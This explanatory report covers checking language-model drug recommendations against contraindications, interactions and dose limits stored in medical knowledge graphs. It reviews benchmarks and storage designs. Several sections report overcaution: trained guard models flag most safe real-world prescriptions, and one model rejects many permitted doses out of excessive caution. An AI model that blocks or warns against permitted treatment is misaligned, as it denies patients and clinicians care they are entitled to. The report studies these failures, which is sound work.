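# Screening language-model drug recommendations with contraindication checks from medical knowledge graphs

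## What a contraindication check does

A contraindication check is software that compares a proposed drug with facts about the patient, and removes or flags the drug if the two conflict. Suppose a woman who is 30 weeks pregnant, with high blood pressure and bronchitis, asks a chatbot for a drug to lower her blood pressure. The chatbot might well name losartan or labetalol, since doctors prescribe both for this. A check would remove losartan, because it can injure or kill a fetus. It would keep labetalol but flag it, because it can tighten the airways of someone with a chest disease such as bronchitis.

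Zhong, Li and colleagues (2025) use this case in *GAP* to illustrate two mistakes a language model can make. GAP (Graph-Assisted Prompts) is a system they built at Peking University and the Chinese company Ant Group to recommend drugs in written consultations. In the first mistake, the model overlooks the pregnancy, which the patient has already mentioned, and recommends losartan. In the second, it recommends labetalol without considering the bronchitis. Both drugs lower blood pressure, but they are wrong for this patient. The researchers also found this kind of error when they examined a model's wrong answers on real consultations.

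The patient loses more if a check rules out labetalol than if it rules out losartan. NICE (2019), the body that writes clinical guidelines for the health service in England, tells doctors to stop losartan and related drugs when a woman becomes pregnant, preferably within two working days of learning of the pregnancy, and to offer an alternative. It suggests labetalol first, then nifedipine, then methyldopa. A check that ruled out labetalol at any mention of chest trouble would therefore remove the drug her doctor would probably consider first. A contraindication check might also remove nifedipine, because NICE noted in 2019 that the manufacturers of some brands specifically contraindicated them in pregnancy.

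### Contraindications, interactions and usage limits

Much of what a check needs to know about a drug stands in the drug label, the official prescribing information that a regulator approves, with sections on contraindications, interactions and dosage. (The label in this sense is a document of many pages, and has little to do with the sticker on the bottle.)

A contraindication is a condition or circumstance in which a patient should not take a drug because the expected harm outweighs the benefit. The 2001 edition of the US Code of Federal Regulations reserves the "Contraindications" heading on drug labels for situations where "the risk of use clearly outweighs any possible benefit". The Food and Drug Administration's guidance document *Warnings and Precautions, Contraindications, and Boxed Warning Sections of Labeling* (2011) adds that only known hazards qualify, not theoretical possibilities.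 If doctors have already observed the harm, its causal link to the drug ordinarily has to be well established. A careful doctor would therefore avoid a drug in more situations than its label lists as contraindications. The label may list the others as warnings or omit them.

Doctors distinguish two grades of contraindication. An absolute contraindication rules the drug out, while a relative one allows it when the benefit justifies the risk. Losartan is absolutely contraindicated in late pregnancy. HPRA's *Summary of Product Characteristics* (2025), the Irish medicines regulator's label for losartan tablets sold as Cozaar, lists the second and third trimesters as contraindications, which covers a woman at 30 weeks. The label gives a weaker warning for the first trimester, "not recommended", but it also instructs doctors to stop the drug immediately once they diagnose a pregnancy.

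Labetalol is an example of a drug with a relative contraindication, and its label shows how hard the grade can be to determine. Viatris' *Labetalol 100 mg Film-coated Tablets*, a British label updated in July 2026, lists high blood pressure in pregnancy as an approved use. Its contraindications include a history of bronchospasm (a sudden narrowing of the airways) or chronic obstructive airways disease, with no exceptions. A few paragraphs later, the warnings advise against the drug in patients with chronic obstructive pulmonary disorders "unless no alternative treatment is available". The contraindication is therefore absolute in one place and relative in another for nearly the same illness, and anyone converting the label into data has to choose between them. Whether either passage applies to the woman in the example depends on what she means by bronchitis, which can be a passing infection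 or a chronic disease.

Labels also differ in where they put the same danger. Organon's *COZAAR (losartan potassium) tablets, for oral use* (2026), the American label for the same brand of losartan, lists two contraindications: hypersensitivity to an ingredient, and use with aliskiren, another blood-pressure drug, in patients with diabetes. The danger to the fetus appears instead in a boxed warning, with an instruction to discontinue the drug as soon as possible. Software that copied only the "Contraindications" section would find this danger in the Irish label but miss it in the American one.

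A drug interaction is a change in a drug's effect or risk caused by another drug taken with it. For example, ibuprofen, a non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drug (NSAID), interacts with losartan. HPRA warns that NSAIDs can weaken losartan's effect on blood pressure, raise potassium levels in the blood and worsen kidney function, sometimes causing acute kidney failure. It advises caution when combining them, especially in the elderly. The warning covers all NSAIDs, so a program can apply it to ibuprofen only if it also stores the fact that ibuprofen is an NSAID.

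The third kind of fact is the usage limit, such as a maximum dose, an age range or a kidney-function threshold. For an adult with high blood pressure, Organon sets the maximum dose of losartan at 100 mg once a day. The Irish label allows up to 150 mg for heart failure, so a dose check must account for the condition being treated. Both labels advise against losartan in children under six, and in children whose glomerular filtration rate, a measure of how fast the kidneys filter blood, is below 30 millilitres per minute, adjusted for body size.

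These kinds of fact overlap. Aliskiren and losartan interact, and the combination is also contraindicated for patients with diabetes on the American label and for patients with diabetes or impaired kidneys on the Irish one. A check that has data on the two drugs but not on the patient's diabetes or kidney function cannot determine whether the combination is contraindicated for that patient.

### Knowledge graphs and language models

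Software cannot apply a paragraph of label text as a rule until someone, or some program, has turned it into structured data. A knowledge graph is one form for such data. It is a database of entities (drugs, diseases, patient states) joined by named relations. Each fact in it is a triple, written as subject, relation, object. A few of the facts above would look like this:

- (losartan, contraindicated in, pregnancy)
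- (labetalol, use with caution in, bronchitis)
- (losartan, interacts with, ibuprofen)
- (losartan, maximum daily dose, 100 mg)

A graph here is a set of points joined by lines. Zhong and colleagues define a knowledge graph as G = (E, R, F), where E is the set of entities, R the set of relations and F the set of facts. Each fact is an arrow of a certain type from one entity to another. Many arrows can meet at one entity, so a program can start from "pregnancy" and follow them back to every drug that the graph marks as dangerous in pregnancy, or start from "losartan" and collect everything recorded against that drug.

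Let P be the set of conditions that hold for the patient. In the simplest check, the software flags a drug d if F contains a triple (d, contraindicated in, c) for some condition c in P. Real checks need more information than this. For example, the first triple in the list omits the trimester, and the last omits the disease that the dose is meant to treat.

A large language model, by contrast, is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word or fragment of a word. It writes an answer by repeating that prediction, each time based on the conversation so far and the words it has already produced. Further training steers it towards useful replies. When such a model recommends losartan, it does so because the name is a likely continuation of a conversation about high blood pressure. Whatever the model learned about losartan and pregnancy is spread across billions of numbers,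 so there is no entry for losartan that a pharmacist could open and correct. If asked directly, a good model will very probably say that losartan is not safe in pregnancy. But it also has to use that knowledge when the question is about blood pressure and the pregnancy came up ten messages earlier.

Many chatbots can now search the web or query a database before they answer. They add the text they retrieve to the conversation, and the model predicts its answer from all of it.

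Looking up a triple is a much more limited operation. It gives the same result every time, and a pharmacist who finds a wrong triple can fix it. But the graph holds only what somebody put into it. If it has no triple connecting a drug with a condition, the software finds no conflict, and the screen looks the same whether the drug is safe or the contraindication is missing from the graph.

### The steps of a check

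A check has five steps. It starts with stored drug facts, such as the triples above. It then needs the patient's facts, which in the example are a pregnancy of 30 weeks, high blood pressure and bronchitis. Next, the software matches the drug against the patient, which includes recognising that Cozaar and losartan are the same substance. It then gives a verdict, for instance that the drug is acceptable, acceptable with caution, or ruled out. Finally, the system acts on that verdict.

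Designers have the most freedom in that last step. They can place the check before the model reasons about the drugs, as a pre-screen that removes or flags candidates, or after it has answered, as a post-check on the drugs it has proposed. They can also decide whether the result is binding. With a hard block, the software enforces the result and the model cannot bring the drug back, whereas the model or a clinician may disregard an advisory warning. In GAP, the software looks up a drug's contraindications, interactions and usage to exclude unsuitable candidates, and uses templates to turn the outcome into sentences. The model then receives those sentences, along with the dialogue and other retrieved material, and writes the recommendation. Zhong and colleagues describe no further step that would stop the model from naming losartan anyway, so the check is advisory, even though its facts come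 from a database.

### What is new since hospital alerts

Hospitals used rule-based drug alerts for decades before anyone used language models to recommend drugs. Typically, a doctor orders a drug on a computer, and the program compares the order with the patient's record. It shows a message if a rule identifies a conflict with an allergy, a diagnosis, a laboratory result or another drug. The doctor then decides what to do, and often dismisses the message. These rules serve much the same purpose as the triples in a knowledge graph.

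When a doctor picks a drug from a menu on a hospital computer, the menu entry carries a code that identifies the drug to check. A language model writes prose, so the system must first work out which drugs the model is proposing. The model may use a brand name, or recommend "a beta-blocker" without choosing one. It may also advise against a drug, and a program that only searched for drug names would wrongly flag the losartan in "you should avoid losartan while you are pregnant".

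The patient's facts now come in a different form too. A hospital record stores many of them as codes and numbers, but a chatbot often has only what the patient has typed. A woman who writes that her baby is due in ten weeks is about 30 weeks pregnant, though she hasn't used the word. Zhong and colleagues also use a language model to extract these facts. It identifies the diseases, symptoms and drugs in the dialogue, and records whether the patient or the doctor has affirmed or denied each disease. It also records age, gender, blood pressure and pregnancy if they are mentioned. The record can cover more than one person, because some people ask on behalf of a parent or a child, and a check that mixed them up would screen the drug against the wrong patient.

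Some facts that a check needs never come up in a chat. Few people know their glomerular filtration rate, a measure of kidney function, and fewer would think to mention it when asking about blood pressure. A hospital may have the figure on file from a recent blood test, but a chat system has to ask for it before it can apply a limit that depends on kidney function. The designers also have to decide what the check should do with a drug when the user doesn't know the figure.

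## How language models go wrong on patient-specific drug risks

A language model that recommends losartan to a pregnant woman may never have learned the rule against using it in pregnancy, or it may have learned the rule but failed to apply it to her. A database of contraindications makes up for a missing rule, but it helps less when the model fails to apply a rule it has already learned. Researchers have found missing rules mainly in small models, and misapplied rules even in some of the strongest models they tested.

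### Rules that models have not learned

Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026), in *LABEL*, tested how much small models know about who should avoid a drug. They wrote 600 questions about contraindications and 600 about indications, the diseases a drug treats. Each question named a drug and offered five diseases, so guessing would score 20%. They tested five sizes of Qwen2.5, Alibaba's 2024 model family. The largest has 28 times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as the smallest. Accuracy on indications rose from 31.5% in the smallest model to 49.8% in the largest, but accuracy on contraindications stayed between 22% and 27% at every size.

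The likely reason is that the text models learn from often leaves out contraindications. Rayeed and colleagues took indications and contraindications for 574 drugs from a medical knowledge graph and checked whether the drugs' Wikipedia articles mentioned them. The articles mentioned about 20% of the indications but only 10% of the contraindications. The link to model errors is only a correlation, because developers do not release their exact training text. Giving the models a better source reduced errors but left many. On questions where the drug's label named the condition, three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters scored 55.8% with a passage from the label, against 40.0% with a passage from Wikipedia and research abstracts.

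In *RxSafeBench*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested models in a setting closer to a chatbot's. They collected contraindications and drug interactions from medical websites and had a language model write doctor-patient conversations that each included one of these risks. They kept 2,443 conversations, 1,063 with a contraindication and 1,380 with an interaction. After each conversation, the model being tested had to choose among three drugs: one that treats the illness safely, one that treats it but is dangerous for this patient, and one unrelated to the illness.

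Guessing would pick the safe drug 33% of the time. DeepSeek-R1, the best of the eight models, picked it in 59.3% of the contraindication cases and 38.1% of the interaction cases. GPT-4 scored 42.9% and 30.4%. The eight models averaged 28.2% on interactions, which is worse than guessing, most likely because they favoured the dangerous drug, which does treat the illness.

Some of the models' apparent mistakes may also come from errors in the answer key. Zhao and colleagues counted a drug as safe if their database listed no conflict for it, so a gap in the database could make a dangerous drug count as correct. They also relied on GPT-4 to vet the conversations. All eight models are now old, so their scores are weak evidence of how a current model would do.

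A fixed case also cannot show whether a model has considered how severe a patient's kidney disease is. A model that simply associates tramadol with kidney disease will answer correctly whenever the disease is severe enough. To test this, a researcher has to change the patient's kidney function value and ask again.

### Rules that models apply to the wrong patient

Hou, Liu and colleagues did this in *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning* with MedPIC-Bench, a set of questions published in August 2026. They started from official recommendations that depend on a stated fact about the patient, such as those in the Beers Criteria, the American Geriatrics Society's list of drugs that may be unsuitable for older people. They turned each recommendation into a structured record with the drug, the patients it concerns, the deciding fact, the recommended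 action and any exceptions, and checked every field by hand against the source. A program then generated questions from the records, and experts reviewed every question.

One rule is that older adults with a creatinine clearance (a measure of kidney function) below 30 millilitres per minute should take a lower dose of immediate-release tramadol, an opioid painkiller. The question describes a 73-year-old man with back pain and a clearance of 52, and asks which of four painkillers needs a lower dose because of his kidneys. The correct answer is none of them, but it would be tramadol if his clearance were 25.

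Hou and colleagues call a case "activation" when a fact about the patient, such as a clearance of 25, makes a rule apply. In a "deactivation" case, the patient's facts mean that the rule doesn't apply, and the model has to drop the warning. The model receives the two cases separately, with no indication that they belong together.

The set has 467 questions, of which 284 are fixed cases and 183 are cases in which the researchers changed a deciding fact. All 28 models did worse on the changed cases, where mean accuracy was 45.1%, compared with 63.6% on the fixed cases. The models scored lower on deactivation than on activation, with means of 37.1% and 57.7%. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of the models.

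| Model | All changed cases | Activation | Deactivation | Both cases of a pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of 28 models | 45.1 | 57.7 | 37.1 | 20.0 |
| MedGemma-27B | 51.4 | 76.1 | 32.4 | 23.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48.1 | 62.0 | 35.3 | 21.3 |
| GPT-5 | 63.4 | 70.4 | 61.8 | 38.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 52.5 | 63.4 | 42.6 | 29.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.8 | 63.4 | 27.9 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.9 | 74.6 | 77.9 | 48.3 |

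The test in the last column is the hardest because a model has to answer both versions of a case correctly. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model, did so for only 48.3% of the pairs.

Hou and colleagues read the models' explanations for wrong answers to deactivation questions. In 85.6% of them the model mentioned the changed fact that should have altered its answer, yet in 69.8% it still chose the same drugs as before. Lingshu-32B, a medical model, made this error on the tramadol question. It mentioned the clearance of 52 and wrote that "none of the above" was correct. It then added that doctors should reduce tramadol in moderate kidney impairment, and chose tramadol.

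The models' scores varied widely with the type of fact that decided the answer. They averaged 84.5% when that fact was whether the patient was pregnant, 51.5% on kidney and dose thresholds, 46.8% on age limits, 39.1% on interactions and 30.0% on rules that depend on another illness. In the opening example, a model is therefore more likely to avoid losartan in pregnancy than to judge correctly whether bronchitis rules out labetalol.

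Medical training helped only partly. Google's MedGemma-27B, a medical version of the general model Gemma 3, scored 76.1% on activation, compared with 53.5% for the general version. On deactivation it scored 32.4%, compared with 10.3%, so it still gave many warnings that did not apply.

These scores probably exaggerate the problem somewhat. An answer counted as correct only if the model picked exactly the right set of options. The correct answer to a deactivation question is often "none of the above", and a model may avoid that option for reasons unrelated to medicine. The cases are also short and invented, and each tests a single published rule, but a real doctor might follow different local guidance. Still, the central result, that the same models did much better when a warning was due than when it was not, does not depend on the exact percentages.

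### Training a model to use the patient's profile

Training might teach models to check patient details more closely and give fewer warnings that don't apply. Khosravi, Wen and colleagues (2026) tried this in *MedGuardBench* with guard models, which are language models that judge a proposed prescription instead of writing one. A guard model reads the prescription and a patient profile with 20 fields, such as age, allergies, kidney function and current drugs. It then decides whether the prescription is safe and identifies any risks from a list of 17 categories.

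The data consist of 5,001 invented prescriptions for 87 common drugs, and slightly more than half of the prescriptions are unsafe. A language model wrote the cases from two drug references, Drugs.com and DrugBank. About half the safe cases look risky at first sight, for instance because the patient has a mild kidney problem that doesn't affect the dose. Five medical students reviewed a tenth of the cases and agreed closely on the verdicts. The researchers set aside 729 prescriptions for testing, covering 11 drugs that did not appear in the training data.

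Recall is the share of unsafe prescriptions that a guard model flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of safe prescriptions that it flags. Both matter because a model that flagged every prescription would have perfect recall but be useless. The table gives both as percentages, before training and after applying the method that generally reduced false alarms most.

| Model | Recall, untrained | False alarms, untrained | Recall, trained | False alarms, trained |
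|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 75.2 | 10.0 | 97.1 | 17.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 95.8 | 47.7 | 97.4 | 9.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 83.2 | 15.0 | 96.0 | 7.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.2 | 64.5 | 96.3 | 13.1 |
| MedGemma-4B | 92.3 | 38.6 | 97.4 | 17.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 88.1 | 33.4 | – | – |

Before training, each model either missed many dangers or flagged many safe prescriptions. After training, Qwen3-8B flagged 34 of the 350 safe prescriptions in the test, down from 167, and missed 10 of the 379 unsafe ones, down from 16. Qwen3-4B caught many more dangers after training, but it also flagged more safe prescriptions.

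The training had two stages. A model first learned to imitate written explanations that connect each risk with a field in the profile. It then learned to write its own field-by-field check before giving a verdict. In this check, the model states what the doctor is prescribing, what rules apply to the drug and how the patient's details bear on them. It then goes through the 17 risks, writing down the evidence for each before answering yes or no.

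The model seems to benefit from writing the check itself. After the first stage, Qwen3-4B had a false-alarm rate of 24.6%. The rate fell to 17.1% when the model wrote the check, but was 24.9% when Khosravi and colleagues put a finished check into the prompt and 26.3% when they just trained the model for longer. They also tried a different second stage, which rewarded models for naming the right risks. This cut Qwen3-4B's false-alarm rate to 12.9%, but raised that of ShieldGemma-2B, a small Google safety model, from 15.4% to 40.1%.

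To test whether the models used the profile, the researchers left it blank. The false-alarm rate of the untrained Qwen3-8B barely changed, going from 47.7% to 48.9%. For the trained version, the rate rose from 9.7% to 29.8%, while recall stayed high at 98.6%. The trained model was therefore using the profile mainly to recognise when a warning was unnecessary, a skill most models lacked in MedPIC-Bench. Recall may have stayed high because the prompt still included a short case description, which can repeat the decisive fact. When the researchers removed the description too, recall fell to 69.1%.

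The researchers also replaced each patient's profile with another patient's. The trained Qwen3-8B then flagged 36.6% of the prescriptions that were safe for the original patient. The researchers did not work out the correct answers for the new profiles, so some of these flags may have been right. The swap shows that the model's verdict depends on the profile's contents, but it does not show that the model interprets them correctly.

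The trained models did much worse on real patients. Khosravi and colleagues took 1,618 cases from side-effect reports, a US health survey and hospital records, and used fixed rules to label each one safe or unsafe. The trained Qwen3-8B flagged 81% to 93% of the safe cases, depending on the source. The rules can miss a danger, so the true rate of false alarms may be lower. Still, a doctor would soon stop reading warnings from a guard model that flags most safe prescriptions. The researchers suspect that the invented profiles were too simple, and that the models learned to treat a detailed profile as a sign of risk.

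### Errors in tools that doctors use

OpenEvidence is a medical search tool that answers doctors' questions and summarises the research behind its answers. Its maker claims that almost two thirds of US physicians actively use it. Jessica Bergsbaken and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin–Madison reviewed earlier research on the tool and asked it specific questions about drug treatment. The UW–Madison School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026) reports that the tool recommended a dangerously high dose of a heart drug and, when asked about managing a miscarriage, summarised research that did not apply to the question. WHSLA's *Article of Interest* (2026), a notice from a Wisconsin association of health librarians, describes mistakes in such summaries as a problem that researchers had largely overlooked.

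A graph that stored the heart drug's maximum dose could have caught the dosing error but not the misused research, since no triple records which patients a study applies to. Because the questions were selected, the answers show only that such errors occur in a widely used tool, not how often.

In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) measured how often AI medical advice could cause harm, and they have since extended the study to models from 2026. They took 100 real questions that doctors had sent to specialists and had other specialists rate the benefit and harm of 4,249 possible actions. They then tested 20 language models and four clinical tools that look up sources before answering. Following the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, and the clinical tools did best.

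More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, in which the system failed to recommend something the patient needed. A contraindication check can't correct an omission because it only examines drugs the model has proposed, and it causes a new omission whenever it wrongly removes a drug. The cases covered tests, referrals and other decisions as well as drugs, so these figures don't show how many errors such a check could prevent.

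Wu and colleagues also altered details that should not have affected the advice, and every model did worse. Models can therefore change their answers in response to irrelevant details, as well as fail to change them when a relevant detail requires it.

### Will better models make the check unnecessary?

These errors may be temporary, and if models learn to apply the rules correctly, nobody will need separate software to do it for them. The Gemini scores support this. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 27.9% of the deactivation questions correctly, and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 77.9%, which was better than its score on activation. The newest models Hou and colleagues tested also include GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all since released stronger models, which may well have closed much of the remaining gap, but no MedPIC-Bench scores for them appear to be public.

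But newer models do not always do better at this task. GPT-5.2 scored 52.5% on the changed cases, while the older GPT-5 scored 63.4%. Kousar, Han and colleagues (2026) found a similar reversal in *Can I Take Another Dose?*, which tested eight models on usage limits. They collected 230 questions about acetaminophen (paracetamol) and ibuprofen, most of them from Reddit, and used the product labels to decide whether each proposed dose was allowed, prohibited or impossible to judge. GPT-5.6-terra answered 54.8% of the questions correctly, while the smaller and older GPT-5.4-mini answered 62.2% correctly. A program that always answered "no" would have scored 49.6%.

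Many of GPT-5.6-terra's errors came from excessive caution. It approved only 51.4% of the permitted doses, but it also approved 14.9% of the prohibited ones and rejected only 48.2% of them outright. The dose limits are printed on the packet, and checking them takes simple arithmetic once the facts are known. When Kousar and colleagues supplied the dosing facts, accuracy improved, but the models could become worse at detecting missing information in the question. *Medical Knowledge Is Not All You Need* (2026) also describes this tendency to answer without the necessary facts about the patient, and reports that it persisted in newer models even after explicit instructions.

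Longer records may cause further errors. The cases in MedPIC-Bench are a few sentences long, whereas a hospital patient's history can run to many pages. In *RxEval* (2026), a test built from real hospital records, models prescribed less accurately late in a patient's stay, when there was more history to consider.

Better models also make a check less useful, even if the check itself stays the same. If a check with the trained Qwen3-8B's recall (97.4%) and false-alarm rate (9.7%) examines 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them unsafe, it flags about 97 unsafe ones and 87 safe ones, so slightly more than half of its flags are right. If a better model makes only 10 unsafe recommendations in 1,000, the check flags nearly all of them but also about 96 safe ones, so only about one flag in eleven is right. The check still prevents some harm, but it must raise far fewer false alarms to remain worth using.

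The case for a check is therefore strongest where the rule is exact and the patient's facts are known, as with a maximum dose or a kidney threshold. Software that compares 52 with 30 will get the tramadol question right every time if the graph contains the number 30. If the graph contains only a triple such as (tramadol, reduce dose in, kidney impairment), the software will make the same mistake as Lingshu-32B.

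## How a drug knowledge graph stores contraindications, interactions and usage limits

A bare triple cannot record a kidney threshold, the stage of a pregnancy, the severity of a risk or the exceptions to a rule. Several well-known drug databases record contraindications in this form.

### Three ways to record a contraindication

Three facts from the Irish label for losartan show how the forms of storage differ. The drug is contraindicated in the second and third trimesters of pregnancy, with a weaker warning for the first trimester. It is also contraindicated in combination with aliskiren for patients with diabetes or impaired kidney function.

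The easiest form is a text attribute, a field in the drug's entry that holds a passage of text:

- losartan, contraindications: second and third trimesters of pregnancy; use with aliskiren in patients with diabetes or impaired kidneys

A pharmacist can read this text field, and it keeps the qualifications, but ordinary software treats it as only a string of characters. A program that needs a list of drugs to avoid in pregnancy has to search every drug's text for "pregnancy", and it will miss an entry that mentions only "gestation".

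An edge is a line in the graph that joins the drug directly to the condition:

- (losartan, contraindicated in, pregnancy)
- (losartan, contraindicated with, aliskiren)

In a simple graph, losartan has one edge to pregnancy and another to aliskiren. A program can easily collect every drug with an edge to pregnancy, but that edge doesn't record the trimester. A designer can add the trimester by pointing the edge at a narrower entity, such as "third trimester", or by attaching a property to the edge, which some graph databases allow. Neither method works well for aliskiren, because that contraindication depends on the combination of losartan, aliskiren and the patient's illness, and an edge joins only two entities.

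A rule node solves this by making the rule an entity of its own, with edges to everything it depends on:

- (rule 1, drug, losartan)
- (rule 1, patient state, pregnancy)
- (rule 1, from week, 14)
- (rule 1, severity, absolute)
- (rule 1, source, Irish label, under "Contraindications")

In the sketch, rule 1 is a circle in the middle with arrows pointing to losartan, pregnancy and the other values. All three facts from the label fit this pattern.

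| Field | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Rule 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | losartan | losartan | losartan |
| Patient state | pregnancy | pregnancy | diabetes or impaired kidneys |
| Stage | from week 14 | before week 14 | – |
| Other drug | – | – | aliskiren |
| Severity | absolute | relative | absolute |
| Source in the Irish label | contraindications | pregnancy section | contraindications |

The next table shows which questions ordinary software can answer from each form.

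| Question | Text attribute | Edge | Rule node |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which drugs are contraindicated in pregnancy? | Unreliably | Yes | Yes |
| Does the rule for losartan differ between week 8 and week 30? | No | No | Yes |
| Is losartan with aliskiren contraindicated for a patient with healthy kidneys and no diabetes? | No | No | Yes |
| Is the contraindication absolute or relative? | No | No | Yes |
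| Which part of the label does the rule come from? | No | No | Yes |

A language model could answer most of these questions by reading the text attribute, but the check would then depend on the model applying a rule to the right patient, which many models did badly in MedPIC-Bench.

Rule nodes take more work to write because someone must decide what to put in each field. The label uses trimesters, so the writer has to choose the week in which the second one begins, and conventions differ slightly. The word "relative" in rule 2 is also an interpretation of "not recommended". A check that showed only a mild caution at week 8 would be too lenient, since the label also includes an instruction to stop losartan once pregnancy is diagnosed.

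The source field helps a pharmacist review such choices, and it should name both the label and the section. Weisbach, Schuster and colleagues (2023) note in *Inconsistencies of absolute drug-drug contraindication reports* that European labels often spread information inconsistently across sections. The British label for labetalol describes a contraindication as absolute in one passage and relative in another. An editor could store these as two rules, each with its own source, so that the conflict stays visible.

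### Why interactions fit a graph

A program can apply the Irish label's warning about NSAIDs to ibuprofen by following two triples: (losartan, interacts with, NSAIDs) and (ibuprofen, belongs to, NSAIDs). An editor can extend the warning to naproxen by adding the triple (naproxen, belongs to, NSAIDs).

When an interaction holds between two classes of drugs, the graph can store it once instead of for every pair. If one class has m drugs and the other has n, storing every pair takes m × n edges. Storing the classes takes m + n edges for membership and one for the interaction. For 20 NSAIDs and 8 drugs in losartan's class, that is 29 edges instead of 160. But a class rule covers every member, so the graph also needs a way to record exceptions.

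In other interactions, one drug changes how the body processes another. Rifampin, a tuberculosis drug, makes the body produce more of an enzyme called CYP3A4, which breaks down the breast-cancer drug abemaciclib. A patient who takes both may get too little benefit from the cancer drug. A graph can store this as a path from rifampin to the enzyme to abemaciclib, and a doctor who sees the path can understand the reason for the warning.

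Allergies have a similar structure. A patient may report an allergy to penicillin, while the prescription names amoxicillin. To find the conflict, the program has to follow edges from amoxicillin to its ingredient and then to the penicillin family. Graph databases are good at searches like this, where the number of steps isn't known in advance.

### Why thresholds fit a table

A usage limit is mostly a number with some conditions attached, and it fits naturally into a row. These are some of losartan's limits from the American and Irish labels:

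| Drug | Patients | Treated for | Quantity | Limit | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| losartan | adults | high blood pressure | daily dose | at most 100 | mg |
| losartan | adults | heart failure | daily dose | at most 150 | mg |
| losartan | children | any | age | at least 6 | years |
| losartan | children | any | glomerular filtration rate | at least 30 | ml/min per 1.73 m² |

A program that has the patient's age, diagnosis and test results can select the rows that apply and compare the numbers. The database can also reject a row that has "severe" where a number belongs or is missing the unit.

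Edges are clumsy for the same job. Kidney function can take any value, so a designer would have to divide the scale into ranges, make each range an entity and draw edges from drugs to ranges. Limits differ between drugs (30 for one, 45 or 60 for another), so the scale would need a division at every limit in any label. The designer could instead keep a vague entity such as "kidney impairment", but that would bring back the tramadol error.

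### Combining tables with a graph

*A Hybrid Knowledge-Grounded Framework for Safety and Traceability in Prescription Verification* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes using both tables and a graph. Its system, PharmGraph-Auditor, checks hospital prescriptions against facts from drug labels. The paper defines the system's knowledge base as H = ⟨R, G, φ⟩, where R is a set of relational tables, G is a graph, and φ is a mapping that connects the two. R holds dosage limits and contraindications. G holds interactions, allergies and the drug classes used to detect duplicate therapy, in which a patient takes two drugs that do the same job.

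Contraindications can be stored in tables, although several public databases store them as edges. A contraindication often combines several conditions, and a table can be filtered on all of them at once. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a rule that applies to patients over 65 with a creatinine clearance below 30 and severe liver impairment.

In practice, φ is a shared identifier. Losartan has the same identifier in the graph and in every table, so a program that reaches losartan through the graph can look up its rows. One drug usually has many rules, so the rules cannot literally fit the formal definition, in which φ pairs each point in the graph with exactly one row. A shared identifier still works for them because any number of rows can refer to the same drug.

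The rule about losartan and aliskiren shows why the link between the graph and the table matters. The interaction between the two drugs fits in the graph, while the requirement that the patient has diabetes or impaired kidneys fits in a table, where it can include a precise kidney threshold. To apply the rule correctly, the software needs both parts and a way to tell that they belong together.

Zhu and colleagues call the split "a theoretical necessity" and support it with estimates of speed. Searching an indexed table of N rows for a range of values takes about log N steps. Following one edge in a graph takes a fixed time regardless of the graph's size, while each equivalent hop between tables takes another log N steps. With a million rows, a path of five edges takes roughly 5 steps in a graph and 100 in tables.

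Speed is a weak reason for keeping a separate table alongside the graph, because a doctor wouldn't notice the delay from searching either one, and some graph databases can also index numbers. Accuracy is a better reason, because a table requires whoever enters a dose limit to fill in the right fields with the right kind of value.

To decide which fields to create, the researchers started with a minimal design and had a language model read sample labels from five areas of medicine, looking for useful information that the design couldn't hold, such as infusion rates. The model tended to propose separate structures for kidney and liver adjustments. Experts merged these into a general "constraint", which can also express limits on age or weight. They stopped changing the design once several labels in a row fitted it. The paper describes this constraint as a node in the graph but assigns numerical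 limits to the tables, so the boundary between graph and tables isn't entirely clear.

Both stores record the source document, section and exact passage for every fact, so a pharmacist who doubts a warning can read the original wording, including any qualification that did not fit the fields.

To test how well software could fill this structure, a senior pharmacist entered the facts from 100 drug documents by hand. About three quarters of the resulting records went into the tables (2,951, compared with 923 in the graph). That share depends on the researchers' rules for dividing facts between the two, and one long label table can produce many rows. Still, it suggests that a graph made only of plain edges leaves out much of what a drug label contains.

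### What existing databases record

GAP, the system behind the losartan and labetalol example, uses CMeKG, the Chinese Medical Knowledge Graph, and a smaller disease graph. Zhong and colleagues describe "contraindications", "interactions" and "usage" as attributes of each drug, which is the text-attribute form or close to it. GAP can rule out losartan if the contraindications attribute mentions pregnancy, but it has to get the trimester or any exception from that attribute's wording.

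*Traceable Drug Recommendation over Medical Knowledge Graphs* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a graph built from Chinese drug instructions. It covers 113,094 drugs, of which 47,367 have recorded interactions. The graph stores each contraindication as a separate node containing only a short text, a design between a text attribute and an edge. One remedy for joint pain has the contraindications "Gestational period" and "Allergic to ginseng", while another has "Use with caution in patients with diarrhea". A ban and a mild caution are therefore the same type of node, and a program has to parse the text to tell them apart.

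In PrimeKG, a large graph for medical research, an edge consists of the name of its relation and the numbers of the two nodes it joins. It has no field for severity, stage, dose or source. *Building a knowledge graph to enable precision medicine*, the paper that introduced PrimeKG, lists 61,350 contraindication edges. PrimeKG stores every link twice, once in each direction, so these edges represent 30,675 pairs of a drug and a disease.

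PrimeKG has ten types of node, including drugs, diseases and symptoms, but none for patient states. Pregnancy can therefore appear only if a disease or symptom vocabulary includes it. PrimeKG's builders wanted to help researchers find new uses for drugs, and an edge with no further detail may be enough for that.

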